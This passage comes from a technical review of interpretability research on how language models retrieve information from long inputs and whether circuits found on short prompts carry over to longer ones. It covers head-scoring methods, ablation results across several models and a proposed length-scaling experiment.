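In another of the paper's illustrations, a 12-token needle contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens. The contrast is the difference between 4.7 and 0.23, which is 4.47. A head's LOCOS score is its average contrast over all answer tokens in the trials the model got right.

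This takes about as much compute as reading attention rows. Because uᵀ W_O is the same for every position, the analyst computes it once for each head and answer word, then needs one dot product per earlier token.

The score counts only what a head adds directly to the output, so it can miss a head whose contribution a later MLP turns into the answer. It also measures the effect on the correct word alone, so a head that raised the logit of every character's name equally whenever it read the needle would score well without helping the model choose between the names.

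### Removing fifty heads

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the model has to understand the needle rather than just match its words. Inputs ran from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. To ablate a head, they replaced its query with an average query, so that the question no longer determined where the head attended. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the correct wording appears in order.

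Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads and scored 0.401 with all of them intact:

| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 ablated | 50 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle, minus attention to other text | – | 0.148 |
| Copying score, measured on ordinary needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying score, measured on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many they removed.

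The second row uses the LOCOS formula without the OV circuit. It achieves about half of the improvement over the best copying score, so about half of the gain came from measuring attention better. The comparison also leaves out query-focused heads, which might have been a stronger baseline.

Ablating 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in four of the other five models and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B. Including the OV circuit helped a lot in some models and made little difference in two. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only version did better, since ablating its top 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. The main advantage of LOCOS is that it worked reasonably well in all the models.

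The method picks heads that push towards the answer and then shows that removing them hurts the answer, which could be circular. To address this, the researchers ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which also push towards the answer, but mostly from text outside the needle. The model's score stayed near its baseline.

They also tested the model on other tasks. It could still name the country a city belongs to, answer questions about well-known facts, and add and subtract about as well as before, which rules out a general collapse. But these prompts are all short, so they don't show whether the ablation harms reading of long text in general. Measuring perplexity on long documents without a needle would help. Bayram did this for his slow dimensions in OLMo-2, and perplexity rose by only 0.9%.

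The ablation also lowered accuracy on other tasks that require retrieval. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Ablating random heads changed accuracy by at most 0.05. In the Gemma and OLMo models, however, ablating the copying heads lowered accuracy on MuSiQue more.

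The 50 heads seem to matter more as a group than individually. When the researchers patched one head at a time, the ten heads with the largest effects included only two of the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

### Strong edges that carry little

This is a problem for any method that chooses which edges to keep by attention score alone. Stream ranks blocks only within each head, so it might keep the edges of both head A and head B. The analyst would then see a strong edge that contributes nothing to the answer and a weak one that matters.

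The weak edge could disappear within a single head. Suppose a head gives more weight to several passages about Paris than to the needle, but its OV circuit writes a name only when it reads the needle. A small k would keep the edges to the Paris passages and drop the edge to the needle, which is the only one the answer depends on.

*Stem* also ranks by the length of the value vector, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because the length doesn't show whether the head writes "Yuki".

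An analyst could instead rank the edges into the answer position by φ, with little extra computation. But this requires knowing which word to explain, and it doesn't work for edges earlier in the text, because heads there prepare information for later layers and may not write anything resembling the answer. For those edges, the analyst could replace u with the gradient of the answer's logit, much as attribution patching does, though this approximation introduces errors.

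### The missing path

A list of retrieval heads covers only the end of the retrieval process. In the Yuki example, it may include the head that reads "Tower" and writes the name. It doesn't show which head moved the name to "Tower", where the model connected the Eiffel Tower with Paris, or how the model formed a query at the last position for someone who lives there. Kamath and colleagues' explanation of "Aunt Sally" included the equivalent earlier steps, but the prompt was only about a dozen words long.

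Some retrieval happens before the model writes anything. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that read text and images together. Masking the top 5% of heads did far more damage when the mask applied during both the prompt and the answer than when it applied only during the answer. So the answer tokens' attention rows are not always enough to find these heads, but adding the question's rows takes little compute.

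Li and colleagues also blocked only the links from the evidence to the question and answer tokens in the selected heads, leaving those heads otherwise intact. Retrieval still got much worse. These direct links therefore matter, but the test doesn't show what happens to the information between them and the output. They acknowledge that a full circuit would also have to include the MLPs, the residual stream and the other heads.

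The positions of the heads suggest that retrieval may happen in several stages. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the query-focused heads are in layers 17 to 20, while the heads with the highest LOCOS scores are in layers 29 to 34. Perhaps the middle layers find the passage and the later ones write out the answer. LOCOS is biased towards late layers because it counts only direct contributions, but patching one head at a time also identified layers 22 to 35. Ablating the query-focused heads and checking whether the later heads still attend to the needle would show whether the later heads depend on them.

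An analyst could look for the rest of the path by working backwards from the positions that the late heads read, computing those positions' attention rows in earlier layers and repeating the process for the positions those rows identify. Following 100 positions would take 100 rows per head, so the computation would still grow only in proportion to T. This works if the information travels through a few positions. If it arrives through thousands of positions, each contributing a little, the analyst would need many more rows and the method would lose its main advantage.

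## Whether a circuit found on some inputs carries over to others

An analyst without enough compute to trace a circuit through 100,000 tokens could trace it through 100, assume that the model does the same thing on the longer input, and confirm this with a few runs on long prompts. That assumption may be wrong, because the strongest receiver heads changed as reasoning traces grew, and the active retrieval heads change from word to word within one answer. But a model may use different heads and still do the same computation. Most research on this question has varied the wording of a prompt, the order of its names or the rarity of its words, and very little has varied its length.

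### The indirect-object task

Much of this work uses indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "After Mary and John sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to" with the recipient's name, here "Mary". GPT-2 small does this almost perfectly, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). In ABBA prompts like this one, the recipient's name comes first, while in BABA prompts, such as "After John and Mary sat down for lunch, John passed the salt to", the giver's name comes first.

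Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small in 2022. It includes heads that mark the repeated name and heads that copy the other name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two variants of the prompt that it should be unable to solve, according to the original explanation. The circuit solved them anyway, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as before. It also did much better than the full model, whose performance dropped.

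The heads carried over, but the explanation of how they worked was incomplete, and the circuit no longer matched what the model did. The same could happen on long inputs, where full models often fail. If an isolated circuit finds the answer in a long text, that is evidence that the model uses the circuit there only if the circuit and the model also tend to fail on the same prompts.

### Why averaging over positions misleads

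Most automated methods look for important connections between components, where a later head or MLP uses the output of an earlier one. They usually add up a connection's estimated effects over all positions, then keep or drop the connection at all of them.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors caused by summing a connection's effects across positions. The first is that positive and negative effects cancel. If a connection has an effect of +100 at "Mary" and −98 at the second "John", its total is 2, so the method discards it despite its large effect at both positions. The second is that small effects at many positions can outweigh a large effect at one. A connection with an effect of 8 at each of 15 positions totals 120 and ranks above one with an effect of 100 at a single position. (These numbers are invented.) Longer inputs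 should make this overestimation worse, because an effect of only 0.01 at each of 100,000 positions adds up to 1,000.

To measure cancellation, the researchers ranked GPT-2 small's connections on the indirect-object task twice, once letting opposite signs cancel and once not. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% for the same ranking method on different subsets of the prompts. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

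Their own method scores every connection separately at each position. Within an attention head, it treats the query, key and value for each pair of positions as three separate links. To score a link, it substitutes the corresponding activation from another prompt, recomputes the head's output, and uses a gradient to estimate how the change would affect the answer. Recomputing the softmax exactly avoids some of the error that ordinary attribution patching makes when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

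Scoring by position requires some way to match positions between prompts. "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the same sentence about the Black Plague have different lengths, so the fifth token may play a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as "Subject", which covers "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in the other. The score of a connection from span A to span B is

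score(A → B) = average over prompts of [ sum over positions i in A and j in B of score(i → j) ]

They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, define the spans and apply them. This worked better when they also told it which tokens most affected the studied model's output. With this information, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two on the date task, as the human-written version did.

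The researchers used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it, and measured how often the circuit alone produced the same next token as the full model. On the date task in GPT-2 small, the position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the indirect-object task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, and on a test of gender bias in Llama. Some of the reduction in size is automatic, because an ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every position to use it at just one.

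This method would be hard to apply directly to long inputs. With three links for each pair of positions, a 100,000-token prompt has 15 billion links per head. Grouping positions into spans doesn't reduce this number, because the method scores individual positions before adding up the scores. Putting all the irrelevant text in one span would give short and long prompts the same list of spans, but adding up scores over 99,900 tokens of filler would bring back the cancellation and overestimation that the method is meant to avoid.

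### A circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that avoids averaging by tracing each prompt separately. It needs only a single forward pass and no second prompt for comparison. It starts with the components that contribute most directly to the right answer. For each attention head among them, it looks for what made the head attend where it did, then repeats this for the earlier heads it finds.

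To do this, ACC++ splits the head's QK circuit into pairs of directions, using a standard matrix factorisation called singular value decomposition. Leaving out the constant √d,

score(t, s) = sum over k of σ_k · (h(t) · u_k) · (v_k · h(s))

where u_k and v_k are the paired directions, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. The residual stream h(t) is itself a sum of what earlier components wrote, so each combination of one component and one direction is a possible signal. ACC++ ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. The signals it had to remove become part of the circuit.

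Unlike Kamath and colleagues' QK attributions, ACC++ measures the effect after the softmax, so it counts a signal only if the signal raises a token's score relative to those of other tokens. However, ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal, and its threshold is a rule of thumb.

On the indirect-object task, the average circuit in GPT-2 small had 154 connections between 85 nodes, where each node is a component at one token position. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit had 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

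Franco and colleagues traced prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order (ABBA and BABA), and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the circuits formed more clusters, which matched the wording. So neither model has a single circuit for the task at this level of detail, even though the prompts are only about 15 tokens long.

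In GPT-2 small, the same head in layer 9 copies the recipient's name whether it comes first or second in the pair, but uses different information to find it in each case. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the layer 9 head uses that mark to find the name. In an ABBA prompt, the recipient is the first item, so the head relies on vaguer signs of parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the researchers call them suggestive. A rule based on the second item in a pair may work for two names but seems unlikely to be enough in a novel with dozens of characters.

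### Different circuits for the same computation

A difference between two circuits may also come from the search that found them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by testing whether a circuit found on one set of inputs works on another. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They used three sets of prompts for each condition and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, tests connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the model's output.

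In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average (Jaccard similarity), and circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands therefore came from variation between searches, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the bands use different mechanisms.

The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. When the researchers added the connections found in only one band to those shared by all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions improved 81 to 97% as much as it did on that band, depending on the model. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Each of the 75 circuits did better than 100 random circuits of the same size.

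To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, ablation confirmed that these two rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

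These results don't necessarily contradict those of ACC++. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying rule unchanged, while reversing two names changes which clues identify the recipient. The circuits in the copying study also record only that one component reads from another, so they wouldn't show a change in the signal it reads or the position it reads from. Franco and colleagues didn't test whether the circuit for one name order works on the other, which could be done by running BABA prompts with only the ABBA circuit active, and the reverse.

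Comparing the structure of circuits isn't enough to tell whether a circuit carries over to long inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that even replacing examples with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit found. An analyst who found different circuits at 100 and 1,000 tokens would still need to test each at the other length.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common ones, but circuits found on the more common words were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and including most of what the others used. Short prompts are probably easier, like the common words, so a search on them may discard connections that the model needs on harder inputs.

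*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models almost always failed arithmetic problems written in words when they didn't use their circuit for problems written in numerals, though using the circuit didn't guarantee success. Similarly, if a model doesn't use its short-prompt circuit on a long input, that might be a sign that it is likely to fail.

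Some ways of testing a circuit can also make it look better than it is. Many studies keep every output of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%. Under this looser test, a short-prompt circuit could seem to work on long inputs because of connections outside the circuit.

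### What heads do outside the task

The circuit for a task also shows only part of what each attention head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text and found that the heads rarely behaved as a narrow task suggested.

One early-layer head was known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year. In 1776, which is split into "1" and "776", the head attends from "776" back to "1". The examples, and the features behind the attention scores, suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A head could have a similar cutoff for the distance between two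 tokens, which an analyst who looked only at short prompts would have no reason to suspect.

Kamath and colleagues had identified another head as one that picks the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, in dialogue and other kinds of text. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general behaviour but don't have a description of it precise enough to test.

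A third head's rule was clear in simple prompts but can be hard to recognise in real text. The simple prompts were 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was in a different country. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city. In ordinary text, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", partly because an earlier head had written information about Zambia there after reading the name of a Zambian charity earlier in the text. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. In a longer text, such information could have come from more places.

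The researchers also suggest that some heads may prioritise one kind of token and attend to another only when the first is absent. On a short prompt without the preferred kind, an analyst would see only the fallback behaviour. A long document is more likely to contain both kinds. Luger and colleagues say that heads that attend over long distances have been studied less, and they would like to see HeadVis applied to long inputs.

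These general-purpose heads make ablation results harder to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own. Ablating such a circuit could therefore lower accuracy at every input length even if the circuit is not the mechanism for the task.

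### Longer lists and added filler

The nearest thing to a direct test of length comes from Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, who studied how models keep track of which things belong together. A typical prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. The model could find the answer in three ways:

- by position, looking up the fourth pair;
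- by name, looking up the pair that contains "Tim";
- by a pointer that leads directly to "tea".

To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers ran a second prompt with the pairs rearranged and a question about Ann, who was now in the second pair and loved pie. They copied the vector at the last position from this run into the first run. If the vector carries a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair of the original list. If it carries a name, the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer, "pie".

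Earlier studies of lists with only two or three groups found that position explained the models' behaviour. With 20 groups, this was true only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position alone accounted for about 20% of the answers, and the models relied more on names and pointers. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined position, names and pointers matched one model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for guessing evenly among the groups. The explanation based on short lists was therefore seriously incomplete for the longer ones.

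Longer lists add competing answers as well as tokens, so the researchers also kept the list fixed and inserted filler sentences, up to 500 tokens between groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same as the length increased tenfold. With more filler, the model relied less on names and slightly more on position, though the positional information became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, that information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The same three mechanisms were still present, but an analyst who assumed the short prompt's proportions would have misjudged which ones mattered.

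The evidence is more encouraging for one attention head. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits that take an answer from a supplied text. They include a head that attends to the answer, which can be used to identify the sentence the answer came from. This method still worked on longer texts in Llama 3 8B and Phi-3, but got worse in Vicuna, which accepts only 2,048 tokens. However, the head also attends to the answer in the text when the model ignores the text and answers from memory, so its continued success doesn't show that the rest of the circuit still works.

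Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a small test of a complete circuit. They removed the ten distractors from their copying task, which shortened the prompt from 21 tokens to 11, and tested the circuit from each length on the other. The accuracies for Pythia-160M were:

| | 11-token prompts | 21-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found at 11 tokens | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found at 21 tokens | 88.9% | 92.4% |
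| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

They report a transfer of 96.7%, because each circuit was nearly as accurate on the other length as on its own. But on the 21-token prompts, the short-prompt circuit was 12 percentage points less accurate than the circuit found at that length. About half of this gap also appeared on the 11-token prompts, so the short prompts seem to have produced a weaker circuit in general. The long prompts in this test were also less than twice as long as the short ones.

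### A test from 100 to 100,000 tokens

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test that keeps a circuit found on short prompts, ablates the rest of the model, and lengthens the prompts in steps until they reach the length of a long document. Such a test would be feasible because researchers would have to search for the circuit only at the shortest length.

The indirect-object task would suit a test of whether a circuit carries over to longer inputs. The analyst could use a model that accepts long inputs, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and add filler sentences that mention no people to make inputs of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. Filler before the first clause would lengthen the input without moving the names farther from the place where the model has to answer. Filler between the two clauses would also increase that distance. The circuit may have a cutoff like that of the year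 head, so the analyst should add intermediate lengths wherever the results change sharply.

The analyst would use a position-aware method to find a circuit in 100-token prompts. At every prompt length, they would keep the circuit's connections intact and replace the activity on all other connections with activity from a prompt that has the same filler but different names. This removes information about the names while leaving activity from the filler nearly normal. Deleting the other connections would also disrupt attention sinks and other processing, so the circuit might fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

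The analyst would mainly measure how much of the full model's preference for the right name the circuit preserves. The analyst should also compare the circuit's answers with the model's on each prompt, including the wrong ones, and ablate only the circuit to see whether the model needs it. Random circuits of equal size would provide a baseline, and a circuit from an unrelated task a stricter one. A circuit found directly at 1,000 tokens would show how much a search at that length can recover.

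If the short-prompt circuit preserved about as much at 100,000 tokens as at 100, while the control circuits did badly, analysts could study this task on short prompts with some confidence. If the circuit failed where the full model succeeded, other components must have contributed, or the names must have reached the answer through the filler. If the circuit and the full model failed on the same prompts, the circuit might have carried over along with its weaknesses, as Gao and colleagues' bracket counter did on long lists. If applying log N scaling to the circuit's heads then restored the right answers, the circuit would still be working as before, and softmax dilution would be the likely cause of the failure.
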